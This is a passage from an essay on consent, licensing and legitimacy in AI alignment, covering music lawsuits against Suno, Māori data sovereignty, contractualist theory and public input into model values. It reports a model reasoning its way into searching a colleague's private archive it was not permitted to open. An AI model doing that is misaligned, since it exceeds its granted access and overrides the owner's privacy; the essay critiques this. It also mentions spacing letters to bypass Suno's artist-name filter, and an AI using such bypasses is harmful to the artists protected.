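The songwriter Jason Isbell, who releases his music on his own label, filed a class action against Suno in Boston on 31 August 2026 with three other musicians, including David Lowery of the band Cracker. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action* reports that the suit contains no copyright claim. The suit relies on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and identity, and on an Illinois law about biometric data such as voiceprints. The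 musicians say they don't claim to own any genre or style.

In one test described in their complaint, an earlier Suno model responded to the prompt "jason isbell" with an Americana song called "Paper Bell", which had clear male vocals and a country twang that the complaint describes as characteristic of Isbell. Suno has said that it filters out artists' names and doesn't use them to label its training data. The musicians reply that the model accepts names anyway and that users can get past the filter by putting spaces between the letters.

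The case shows that Warner's settlement did little for outsiders. According to the complaint, the settlement promised control over names and voices only to participating rightsholders and the creators associated with them. The musicians also argue that a record company's right to license a recording doesn't include the right to license the performer's identity. If they are right, even a musician whose label has signed with Suno may still have a claim, because the label had no power to waive it.

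Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, reports that new plaintiffs, including The Chicks and the estate of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón, joined the case on 24 November. They say that v6, the model for which Suno licensed music, still responds to artists' names. "Franz Nicolay", the name of another plaintiff, produced folk-punk led by an accordion, and "Willie Colón" produced trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics. Suno says its current models convert a name into a general description of musical characteristics. That could explain the accordion, but it is harder to see how it explains Colón's name in the lyrics. The two sides may also disagree about whether a good enough description of a musician amounts to imitation.

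The next day, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss the case. The denial was procedural, because the musicians had just replaced the complaint it addressed, and Suno can try again. Suno had argued that the original plaintiffs couldn't sue under the laws of states where they didn't live, so their lawyers found musicians in ten more states. The suit now relies on publicity laws in fourteen states and Puerto Rico, and musicians from elsewhere may get nothing from it.

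Musicians evidently don't need to be famous to sue AI developers. David Woulard, a Chicago firefighter and songwriter, leads a group of independent artists who had sued four developers, including Google, by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists’ Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026). But class actions create another problem of representation. Isbell's lawyers say that Suno took the identities of millions of musicians. If the case settles, twenty musicians will have agreed to terms for everyone in the class, and they might accept money when others would have insisted on a working filter.

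### Interests that belong to a community

Some interests belong to a community, and no member can bargain them away alone. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has built language tools around this idea. RNZ (2024), the country's public radio broadcaster, describes Te Hiku Media as a charity that belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes.

Te Hiku has digitised more than thirty years of recordings, including about 1,000 hours of people speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language, and has helped build an automatic transcription service. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* explains that its current project is a platform that would let smaller Indigenous communities make similar tools. Technology companies offered to buy its data, but Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* reports that Te Hiku refused. Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku recalled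 that the authorities had beaten the language out of his grandparents' generation, and objected that companies now wanted to "sell our language back to us as a service".

An ordinary licence would not meet this objection. Suppose a fluent speaker sells a developer 100 hours of her own speech. The recordings are hers, and she may be happy with the price. But the developer can use them to build a product that speaks a language belonging to all its speakers, and the others have not agreed to that. If several hundred speakers did the same, each sale could be fair, but the community would still have lost control over something it never decided to sell. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* quotes a Māori expert, Shedlock, who calls individual ownership of data "a very Pākehā" (European New Zealander) idea because information about a family or tribe is inherently collective.

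Te Hiku combines individual consent with collective control. It trains its models only on material that people have agreed to contribute, and the contributors keep ownership. Anyone who uses the tools must accept a licence based on kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, which forbids uses such as discrimination. The conditions RNZ published in 2024 for access to some recordings ruled out financial gain and any reuse beyond what had been agreed. They also required a review of whether the tools were improving at handling dialects and transcribing names no longer in use. That requirement concerns how well an AI system handles particular people's speech, so it is much closer to a value specification than anything in the *Bartz* settlement.

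Te Hiku could obtain such terms because it had the recordings and the trust of the people in them. It has little other protection. B2B News' *Treasury put Treaty obligations on the balance sheet* cites a 2024 report that New Zealand law cannot protect the database. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model that had learned some Māori from audio on the web. Although Te Hiku could refuse to sell its own archive, it couldn't stop others from using the language.

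It is also unclear who can represent all the speakers of a language. Five northern iwi can decide about their own archive, but Māori elsewhere have other dialects and may want other terms. Some may prefer a commercial tool now to a community one later. Even a fully representative body might struggle to put its values in a contract. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, a journal article about the broadcaster, presents Māori self-determination as a way of life rather than a set of legal clauses or principles.

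### People the deal itself harms

The translators in the example lose because of the model, but other people lose because of the agreement itself and would have been better off if the developer had used the data without one.

Small developers are the most obvious case. Afiesh argues that licensing favours dominant companies, but the size of this effect depends on how the price is set. Suppose a licence costs a flat $10 million. A large developer that expects to gain $100 million from the data will buy it. A start-up that expects to gain $6 million won't, even if its use would cost the owner almost nothing. If the owner charged 10% of the gain instead, the large developer would still pay $10 million, and the start-up could afford its $600,000. By charging this way, owners could avoid much of the harm to small developers, though they may prefer a fixed payment that doesn't depend on the developer's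 accounts.

Start-ups can also train models without negotiating licences. In June 2025 the non-profit research group EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain or openly licensed text. The seven-billion-weight models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 of the same size. Llama 2 was then two years old, so a start-up using this text could build a useful model but probably not compete with the leading ones.

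Readers can also lose access, because free copies reduce what a site can charge for its data and so give it a reason to block them. In 2024 Reddit began blocking search engines that hadn't accepted its terms. New posts stopped appearing in Microsoft's Bing but still appeared in Google, which had a contract, though Reddit denied that the contract was the reason. In August 2025 Reddit also restricted the Wayback Machine, a non-profit archive of old web pages, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from it. People who used the archive to check what someone had written on Reddit lost most of that access. Reddit might have blocked these services even if it had no licences to sell, but the licences gave it another reason to do so.

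### Suing and lobbying

Defenders of bargaining can reply that people left out of a deal keep their right to sue and can ask a legislature for help. The Isbell and Woulard suits support this, as does the case that Universal and Sony continued after Warner settled. Lobbying can also work, as when British creators objected so strongly to an opt-out for AI training that the government dropped it as its preferred option.

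This reply helps people who have a legal right and can find a lawyer. It offers little to the Reddit user who has already licensed her posts or the copywriter who has lost clients to a chatbot, because neither has a legal claim to keep. They can lobby, but the British campaign relied on trade bodies that could send thousands of people a template letter. Translators might organise in the same way, but residents affected by predictive policing may not even know that the software exists.

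A deal can also weaken people outside it by depriving them of a powerful potential ally. While Warner was suing Suno, it had the same reason as an independent singer to want a court to rule against unlicensed training. Under their deal, Warner now earns money when Suno does well. It may still support stronger copyright, which would raise the value of its licence, but it has less reason to join a session guitarist who wants limits on music generators themselves.

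### Whether early deals help later claimants

Another reply is that the first groups to bargain raise the standard for everyone else. Suno's retirement of its old models is good evidence of this, because it benefited many musicians who had never heard of the negotiations. Licences for independent artists also followed those for the major labels. These licences may strengthen the next copyright owner's case in court.

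But some of the benefit to outsiders has come from companies that refused to settle. The country singer Tony Justice is suing Suno on behalf of independent musicians. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno faces another allegation of ‘stream-ripping’ from YouTube* describes his claim that Suno got around YouTube's protections to download songs. The site later reported that Judge Saylor had let Universal and Sony bring a similar claim, and that two days later he cited that ruling to keep Justice's claim alive. If both companies had settled when Warner did, Justice would not have had that ruling to use.

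The improvements also don't reliably reach the people who work for the companies that sign the agreements. The American Federation of Musicians, a union whose members include session players, is suing Universal and Warner over their deals with Suno and Udio. Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* notes that AI is also at the centre of the union's contract talks with the labels. Through lawsuits and bargaining, unionized musicians can fight for the money and may get a share.

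Reddit's users have no union, and higher prices for data bring Reddit more money without giving its users a claim to any of it. A second or third licence on the same terms would also pay Reddit. To improve the users' position, somebody would have to change who takes part in the talks, and neither Reddit nor the developers buying its data have much reason to do that.

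## Whether agreement makes terms legitimate

According to premise 3, freely given agreement makes a term legitimate, so the people it binds have reason to accept it even if they dislike it. The translators who lost work and the residents under extra police surveillance agreed to nothing, so the premise gives them no such reason. The premise may still hold for people who do sign, depending on how they came to sign.

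### What consent needs in order to bind

Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in connection with governments. David Hume's *Of the Original Contract* (1748) disputes Locke's idea that staying in a country counts as consent. Hume argued that a peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice about leaving. He compared this to saying that a man consents to a ship captain's authority by staying on board, though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he jumped off.

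A man carried aboard a ship while asleep has no consent-based duty to obey the captain, because he never had an alternative. A passenger who bought a ticket would also drown if she left in mid-ocean, but she could have stayed ashore, so she has reason to follow the captain's rules. Whether agreement binds people depends on whether they have a real alternative when they agree.

Hume's essay suggests three more conditions. People need to know what they are agreeing to. Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. People also need a fair starting position, since consent mixed with fraud or violence "cannot have any great authority". Finally, anyone who agrees on behalf of others needs the authority to do so. Hume doubted that parents could bind their remotest descendants, and pointed out that in the English Revolution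 of 1688 the majority of seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million.

An agreement can meet these conditions to varying degrees. In *The Port Caledonia and the Anna*, an English case from 1903, a tug's master demanded "£1,000 or no rope" to tow a ship in danger. The ship's captain agreed, but the court refused to enforce that price and awarded £200. The captain had no real alternative, but he still owed a fair price. Fair terms matter more when people have less choice about agreeing.

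Agreements can also go out of date. Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, argues that a consensus among representatives of everyone affected would lend some moral legitimacy to a shared definition of "aligned", but that people may soon stop accepting the definition if nobody updates or enforces it. For example, a singer who licensed her voice for a model that reads audiobooks has not necessarily agreed to its use in a later version that holds conversations.

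### Payment after the fact

Suppose a developer has trained a model on an illustrator's pictures without asking, and now offers her $500 to sign a release. Like the man on the ship, she did not choose to be in this situation. She can still turn down the money and sue. But if she never registered her copyright, a lawsuit would probably cost more than she could win, which leaves her choosing between $500 and nothing.

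She may also not know which pictures the developer used, what it earned from them or what it paid other illustrators. The *Bartz* authors could read a judge's estimate of what their claims might be worth, but someone who gets a private offer usually has no such estimate. If she has transferred her rights to an agency, the agency may be able to sign without asking her.

Her starting position is also worse than it was before the training. In the earlier example, a group could charge 60 for permission but only 20 to settle a lawsuit with a one-in-four chance of success. The developer saved 40 by not asking first. If the cheaper agreement were as legitimate as one made beforehand, developers could improve their terms by using people's work first and negotiating later.

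If she signs and takes the $500, she has good reason not to sue next year, since otherwise nobody could ever settle a dispute. But she has only given up a claim. She has not permitted the training, because permission has to come before the act. The developer can truthfully say that it settled with her, but not that she agreed to the use of her pictures.

An offer made before training is much better. When HarperCollins asked authors whether they would accept $2,500, an author who said no kept her book out of the deal. Premise 3 is fairly secure for agreements like this, as long as the terms affect only the people who sign.

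Terms about a model's behaviour usually affect people who never agreed to them. If novelists and a developer agree that a chatbot will not summarise novels published in the last five years, a dyslexic student who relies on summaries has to live with the rule. The novelists' consent gives her no reason to accept it. Hume called consent the best and most sacred foundation of government, but thought it so rare that governments must have some other foundation as well. Rules for a chatbot that millions of people use also need another foundation, because few of those people will have consented to them.

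### Agreements that nobody made

One possible foundation for legitimacy is hypothetical agreement. On this view, a rule is legitimate if people would agree to it under fair conditions, whether or not they ever have. Philosophers disagree about what those conditions are.

John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from an "original position", in which they do not know their own talents, tastes, ambitions or convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes them as trustees who choose for particular people without knowing morally irrelevant facts about them. A trustee who might represent either a record company or a session guitarist can't favour one over the other, or exploit the threat advantage that Rawls objected to. Rawls argued that people in this position would secure equal basic liberties for everyone, and then allow inequalities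 only if they benefited the worst-off.

In T. M. Scanlon's version, people know who they are, but they want principles that nobody with the same aim could reasonably reject. To test a principle, they compare the strongest objection any one person has to it with the strongest any one person would have to the alternatives. Smaller objections from different people are not added together to outweigh a larger one. Scanlon gives the example of Jones, who is trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. No single viewer's disappointment compares with his pain, so the station should free him immediately, however many people are watching.

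In David Gauthier's theory, bargainers care only about their own advantage. They start from a position free of force and fraud, and each agrees because the deal leaves them better off. People with nothing to contribute have no claim to a share under this theory.

In *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, Stark (2000) calls theories like Scanlon's morally constrained because they build moral ideas, such as freedom from coercion, into the imagined situation. She calls Gauthier's theory unconstrained because its bargainers are ideal only in being rational and well informed. The two kinds of theory can lead to different rules for an AI system.

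### May a model imitate a living author's style?

Suppose users ask a model for new novels in the style of a living novelist, and some of them sell the results. Copyright generally protects an author's words but not her style, so the law leaves largely open how to treat such requests and sales.

Rawls designed the original position for a society's main institutions, so applying it to a single rule about AI is a stretch. But choosers who might turn out to be the novelist, a reader or an aspiring writer would probably want to protect freedom of expression, which has always included imitation. They would then consider who is worst off. If the worst off are writers who can no longer make a living, the choosers might allow imitation but tax AI companies to support those writers. If they are people who can't afford books, the choosers might allow imitation without the tax.

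Under Scanlon's test, the novelist could object that the model floods the market with substitutes for her books and takes away her control over a voice she spent decades developing. A reader who can't get an imitation has a much weaker objection, because the model can still write other novels, and a million such readers would not make that objection stronger. The model should therefore not write substitutes for the novelist's books without her permission. It could still write a birthday poem in her style, since her objection to that would be trivial.

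Gauthier's bargainers would look for a deal that benefits both sides. The developer might pay the novelist a royalty to let the model imitate her, provided it needed something from her, such as the use of her name. If another novelist's style would please users just as well, she would get very little, even if she strongly objected to being imitated.

Others might apply these theories differently, especially Rawls's, which depends on who is worst off. Still, a developer that defends a rule by saying everyone would agree to it has to explain under what conditions they would agree. In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar criticise a theory of moral psychology for conflating bargaining for advantage with justifying oneself to others. They think fairness is indispensable to explaining moral judgements when one side is in a stronger position, as developers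 usually are.

### How alignment researchers use these ideas

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argued that alignment researchers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, instead of trying to identify the true morality. In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk based on work with Geoffrey Keeling, Gabriel (2025) criticised the popular alternatives of aligning AI with human intentions or making it helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling object that both give too little guidance when an AI system affects several parties, and that neither takes seriously the need to justify the system's conduct to those parties. They propose that AI should follow principles that come from a process that treats everyone's claims fairly.

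A company can make a chatbot helpful, honest and harmless without asking anyone else what counts as harm. On Gabriel and Keeling's view, the company would owe an explanation to someone whose idea of harm it ignored, even if the chatbot's answers were good.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate separate standards for each role that AI plays, so that a self-driving car and a personal assistant follow different norms. They don't think groups need to resolve every disagreement, because each group can run its own system if that system hardly affects outsiders. Agreement matters most when one group's system could seriously harm another, and in those cases they hope people will negotiate minimum safety standards.

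They lean towards Scanlon's account of what makes an agreement fair. In their view, developers should be able to justify an AI system's goals to each person on grounds that none could reasonably reject, and mutual benefit alone is not enough. They suggest that this could support the copyright veto mentioned earlier, because respecting people includes taking their ownership claims seriously. By this standard, Warner's agreement with Suno is legitimate only if it can also be justified to the session guitarist, however much both companies gain.

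### Cheaper ways to approximate agreement

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, by the psychologist Sydney Levine and eleven co-authors, including Zhi-Xuan and Gabriel, tries to turn contractualism into a method that an AI system could use. It adapts a theory of how humans make moral decisions, set out in *Resource-rational contractualism* by Levine, Chater, Tenenbaum and Cushman. The ideal is the agreement that rational people would reach with perfect information and unlimited time. It is usually impossible to work out that agreement, so the system chooses among methods that differ in accuracy and in how much effort they take. It can save effort by simulating a negotiation or reusing an old result, and by settling a general rule instead of a single case.

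| | A single case | How much each person's welfare counts | General rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People negotiate | Those affected meet and decide | Health officials agree how to divide limited resources | A legislature passes a law |
| The system simulates agreement | It imagines a negotiation | It infers how much an action seems to value each person | It imagines everyone following the rule |
| The system reuses old results | It follows a precedent | It applies stored weights | It applies a stored rule |

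The paper offers a formula for choosing a method. If Δ*u*ᵢ is what person *i* would gain from the result, and *C* is the cost of the method, the system should choose the method with the highest expected value of

(Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ) − *C*.

This is the Nash product, extended to *n* people. A simulation is worth running if what it reveals about people's interests is expected to increase the product by more than the simulation costs.

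This formula has two problems. It measures gains from a baseline without cooperation, so somebody has to choose that baseline, which brings back the difficulties over threats and fair starting points. The choice of method also depends on the units. Suppose two people would each gain $10 from a careful method and $9 from a simple rule, and the careful method costs $20 more. In dollars, the products of their gains are 100 and 81. The difference of 19 is less than the extra cost of 20, so the formula favours the simple rule. In cents, the products are 1,000,000 and 810,000. The difference of 190,000 is more than the extra cost of 2,000, so the formula favours the careful method.

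Taking the *n*th root of the product would fix the units. The careful method would then be worth an extra $1, which is less than $20. Levine's team present the formula as only one option, and in their experiment the models chose a method by following written instructions.

### A negotiation inside a model

The simulated negotiation prompt introduced earlier tells a model to list the people and the possible actions, including creative ones that the story doesn't mention. The model should then imagine everyone bargaining with perfect information, unlimited time and unlimited computing power, assume that the decision won't necessarily set a precedent, and answer yes or no. The prompt also tells it to treat the result as the moral answer and to ignore any other ideas about morality, including rights.

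The researchers compared this prompt with three others. One asked only for a yes or no, and another told the model to apply the most obvious rules. The third let the model choose between applying a rule, if the case was ordinary or the stakes were low, and simulating a negotiation, if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate.

The researchers developed the prompts on 130 stories about a man named Hank. In each, a rich stranger offers him money to interfere with an absent neighbour's property. In a hard case, Hank would get $1 million for replacing one flower with a plastic one. They counted this as acceptable, because the neighbour would presumably agree for a share of the money. In an easy case, Hank would get ten cents for pouring concrete down the drains. The main test ran four models from 2025 (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini) on 240 stories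 about AI agents, half easy and half hard.

All the prompts worked well on the easy cases, but the rule-based prompt did badly on the hard ones. Simulated negotiation was nearly perfect on both. It also produced the most text, which the researchers used as a measure of computation. The prompt that let the model choose fell between these two in accuracy and computation, and it helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

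In one hard case, an assistant working for a manager named David needs an old work email to keep a launch on schedule. The email is in the personal archive of a colleague, Chloe, which the assistant generally may not search, and Chloe can't be reached for days. A successful launch would bring the team a $1.2 million bonus pool and two years of job security. When it applied rules, DeepSeek R1 refused to open the archive. When it simulated a negotiation, it concluded that Chloe would probably consent, since she would share in the benefits, and agreed to open it, which the researchers counted as the correct answer.

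The researchers defined the correct answers as those that would benefit everyone, which gave a large advantage to a model told to look for mutual benefit. The right answer was yes in every hard case and no in every easy one. The experiment's main purpose was to show that models can follow these instructions and save computation by using rules for simple cases, and it does show that. It doesn't show that a real Chloe would agree. The researchers could test this cheaply by asking office workers whether they would want an assistant to open their archives in that situation.

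The assumption about precedent is also unrealistic for a widely used assistant. If every copy opens private folders whenever it expects the owner to consent, no one's folders are really private. Chloe might agree to one search but object to working under that policy. Levine's framework includes a method for dealing with this, imagining everyone following the rule, but the experiment didn't test it.

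It is also unclear whether people regard mutual benefit as moral. In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked participants about two scenarios with a "rational" bargaining outcome. More than 80% judged the outcome immoral in one scenario, and "immoral" was the most common answer in the other. Two scenarios are limited evidence, but they suggest that an AI system could maximise the Nash product and still seem to most people to be behaving badly.

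### A contract that is no contract

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a more basic objection in *The Original Position* (1973). He wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a pale form of an actual one. Suppose Dworkin would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value, which he then learned on Tuesday. A court can't fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday.

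A developer could easily make the same mistake. Someone who posted on a forum in 2015 might have let a company train on her posts for free, because she didn't know that they would be valuable or that a chatbot might one day compete with her. The fact that she might have agreed then doesn't entitle a developer to use them for free now.

Dworkin accepted that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. If a man is unconscious and bleeding, a doctor may give him a transfusion because he would want it if he were awake. The doctor is guessing what the man wants now, in his actual circumstances. The assistant is making the same kind of guess about Chloe, so its guess is more defensible than the argument about the painting. But the doctor knows that nearly everyone wants to live. The assistant has much weaker evidence about how Chloe feels about her private archive, and less is at stake if it waits.

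Dworkin also explained what hypothetical agreement can do. In his example, two people playing poker discover that a card is missing. One wants to abandon the hand and says that the other would surely have agreed to this before the game. The other made no such promise, but the argument still points to a good reason for abandoning the hand: the solution is so fair that only someone about to win would object. Rawls similarly defended the original position as combining conditions we already accept, or could come to accept after reflection. On this reading, imagining an agreement helps people see which reasons count.

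Dworkin worried that people's interests change once they learn who they are. In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues published five relevant studies, in which 2,508 people chose principles for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Participants who didn't know their own position in the group were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst-off. They were also more likely than others to stick with their choice after learning their position, when self-interest gave them a reason to change it. This suggests that they still found the reasons for their choice convincing, although they had much less to lose than people do in real life.

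Stark goes further in defending hypothetical agreement, arguing that Dworkin's objection matters where people normally need to give their consent, but that most moral duties don't depend on consent. People have a duty not to hurt others, for example, whether or not they have agreed to it. A theory like Scanlon's can therefore explain why hurting people is wrong without claiming that anyone made a promise. Stark also warns moral theorists against presenting hypothetical consent as the next best thing to actual consent.

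If Stark is right, the table of methods above misleadingly presents a simulated negotiation as a cheaper version of a real one. A chatbot should refuse to help a stalker find his victim whether or not the stalker has agreed to that rule, and for such rules it is useful to ask what nobody could reasonably reject. But a developer that wants to copy a singer's voice needs her permission, and a simulated singer can't give it. Levine's team describe a town that bans noise after 10 p.m., where every neighbour has consented to a New Year's party. An officer who knew this could sensibly let the party continue, relying on the neighbours' actual consent rather than a guess about what they would say.

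### Speaking for absent people

A model that simulates absent people may also misrepresent them. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and used the transcripts to build simulations of them. The simulations predicted a person's survey answers 85% as accurately as the person reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Simulations built only from demographic details scored about 71%. So a model can represent someone fairly well if it has a lot of information about them, but it often has the least information about the people missing from a negotiation. Predicting a survey answer is also easier than predicting what someone would demand in return for a concession.

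Errors are especially likely to go unnoticed when the person using the model has a stake in the result. David's assistant simulated Chloe's side of the conversation and concluded that she would agree to what David needed. A developer that simulates musicians chooses which musicians to include, what information to give the model about them, and what happens if they refuse. It could run several versions of the simulation and publish the one that suited it best. Outsiders would need the prompts and the full results to detect this.

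Simulated people also can't walk out, sue over a broken promise or raise a point missing from the model. A model built only on the fact that actors want money and control over their faces might never have produced their union's rule against using replicas during a strike. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are willing to use hypothetical agreement, but they write that we had better make sure "that a 'we' exists to endorse" the standards. They want institutions that hold AI systems accountable and represent people's interests fairly.

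Hypothetical agreement is better at including people who could never attend a negotiation, and it can give them equal standing. Under Scanlon's test, a novelist's objection to a model that copies her counts just as much if she missed a registration deadline as if she registered in time. A dyslexic student's interests also count in deciding whether a chatbot may summarise novels.

Whom an agreement test protects depends on the version of the test. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that judgements about animals and future people are hard to explain as agreements. Neither group can offer anything in return for good treatment, so a test based on mutual benefit is likely to leave them out even if someone speaks for them. Rawls's trustees or Scanlon's objectors could give them more weight, but only if the theory starts from the premise that they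 count.

Developers could combine the two approaches. After novelists and a developer agreed on the rule about summaries, someone independent of both could identify who else it would affect and what their strongest objections would be. The dyslexic student's objection might lead to an exception for disabled readers, which the novelists could then accept or refuse. Levine's team suggest the reverse order, in which AI systems first argue on behalf of different groups and a human committee then accepts or rejects the results. A committee that included people from the affected groups and could really say no would restore some of the power that simulated people lack. But its members could speak for everyone else in those groups only if they had the authority to do so.

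## Turning agreed terms into a model's values

Even a committee with full authority can only give a developer written terms. Premise 4 assumes that the developer can then make the system comply with them. Suno did this for a term about training data by building new models from different recordings. A term about how a model should treat people is harder to implement, partly because it rarely applies only to those who agreed to it.

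### Separable works and shared conduct

A novelist can keep her book out of a model's training data by refusing a licence, while other novelists sell licences for theirs. They don't have to persuade each other, because the developer can leave out her file, and most users never notice.

A model's conduct is harder to divide. Suppose one group of parents wants a chatbot to answer a fifteen-year-old's questions about sex in confidence, and another wants it to urge her to talk to her family first. The chatbot has to do something when she asks. If the first group wins, the second can only stop using the product, and its children's friends will still use it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a similar point about principles that the public chooses by voting, where the majority's choices also govern the model for users who disagreed.

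If talks over permission to use a book fail, the developer can't use it, but if talks over the model's conduct fail, the model keeps behaving as the developer had already decided.

Some works are less separable than they seem. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft gave a language model extra training to remove its knowledge of the Harry Potter books. It stopped continuing the stories, but other researchers later recovered some of that knowledge. Some conduct is separable, since OpenAI can stop its video generator from imitating Bryan Cranston without changing what it does for actors who have opted in. A term is separable if it concerns something that is identifiably one person's, such as her book, face or voice. Terms about honesty or kindness to frightened patients are not separable, because those qualities don't belong to any one person.

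### Models that adapt to each user

Personalisation reduces the need for a shared rule. A chatbot can be blunt with one patient and gentle with another, or give religious advice only to people who want it. Groups with different values don't have to bargain over answers that affect only the user.

But many answers affect people other than the user. If a landlord asks for help with an eviction letter, the tenant's settings don't affect the reply. Somebody also has to choose the default and decide which settings to allow. Few website owners change a default about AI training, and chatbot users may rarely change theirs either, so the parents in the example would still have reason to fight over the default.

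Personal settings can also change the people who use them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has an AI assistant. Each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and, at every step, closes a fraction *λ* of the gap between the estimate and the user's current values. The assistant also pulls the user towards its estimate with strength *α*. Experience pulls the user with strength *w* towards the values that best suit current conditions. If those conditions change at a steady speed *v*, and we ignore the influence of friends and chance, the equations imply that the user's values trail behind by

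(*v*/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*).

Without the assistant, the lag would be *v*/*w*. An assistant that has a strong influence but learns slowly, say *α* = 0.3 and *λ* = 0.1, makes the lag four times as long. If it learned faster, with *λ* = 0.6, the lag would be only 1.5 times *v*/*w*. Tomašev and colleagues also describe "trust traps", in which a user keeps relying on an assistant because it agrees with her, although both are out of date. This also affects her friends, because people in the model influence one another.

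This is a simulation, and it assumes that some set of values suits current conditions best, which many people would dispute. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that each person can choose an assistant's values without affecting anyone else.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Personalisation serves one user at a time. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes it from pluralism, because predicting what one person wants doesn't show that a system represents disagreement across a population. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a system could represent that disagreement. As an illustration, someone might ask a chatbot whether her widowed father should move in with her.

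An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a specified viewpoint, such as one that puts duty to parents first. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of Japanese adults would answer yes to a question, a model matched to that population answers yes 70% of the time.

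Each kind requires someone to make an important choice. For the first, they must decide which answers are reasonable, and may give a fringe view too much credit. For the second, they must decide which viewpoints to allow, and the model may reduce those viewpoints to stereotypes. For the third, they must choose the population, and the model will repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. The daughter would also get poor advice, because the model would give her a single answer chosen more or less at random.

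Ordinary post-training appears to make models less representative of people's opinions. Sorensen and colleagues compared the distribution of models' answers with that of survey answers, using a distance that is 0 when the two are identical. For opinions in Japan, the distance for one version of Google's Gemma rose from 0.33 before post-training to 0.51 afterwards. It also rose for almost every other model they tested.

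A model can match a population's overall preferences exactly and still be wrong about the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group prefer option A. A model that gets the groups backwards still matches the overall figure of 50%. Of the 29 studies that met Wu and Bodhwani's criteria for measuring pluralism, four looked at the range of reasonable views, and none of the four checked whether that range included the views of a particular country or subgroup.

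Bargained agreements resemble these three kinds of pluralism loosely at best. The *Bartz* settlement resembles none of them, because it is about money and deleted files. Suno's planned remixes are a little like steerable pluralism, since a user will be able to ask for a participating artist's voice, but a voice is not a set of values. News licences could give a chatbot a wider range of views to present, but developers choose publishers for their archives, and a small community paper may not get an offer. Opt-outs probably make the mix of opinions in the training data less representative, because large and reputable sites are the most likely to leave. A collective agreement sets one standard for everyone it covers. The actors' rule on synthetic performers is a compromise, so it may not match the view of anyone on either side.

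### Asking the public

Developers have also asked members of the public what a model's values should be. The best-known example is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. It builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on its own judgements of which answer better fits a written principle.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on other people's statements and adding new ones. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training on principles couldn't fulfil, leaving 275 statements.

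Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups, one almost twice as large as the other. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. This has the same form as the Nash product measured from zero. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller would score 0.48. One supported by 75% of each group would score 0.56, despite having fewer supporters in total.

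The lowest score among the statements included in the constitution was 0.723. Even if everyone in one group supported a statement, it needed support from about 72% of the other. The smaller group could therefore keep out principles it disliked without a lawsuit or anything to sell. But leaving out a divisive principle doesn't settle the question behind it. A model with no principle on confidentiality still has to respond when a fifteen-year-old asks about sex.

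The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one that Anthropic already used. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and it described good conduct more often than it prohibited bad conduct. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did equally well at language and mathematics.

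It also reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion. People may want a chatbot that doesn't share their politics, in which case matching their opinions would go against their wishes.

In the experiment, the researchers didn't directly measure whether the model followed each principle, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Later models still seem to handle conflicts poorly. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 difficult prompts involving conflicting values, disagreement or missing information, and gave them to four models. By their criteria, only 13.7% of the responses dealt with the difficulty properly. The pilot was small and the prompts were artificial,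 so the exact figure means little, but a developer shouldn't assume that a model will resolve conflicts the way the public would.

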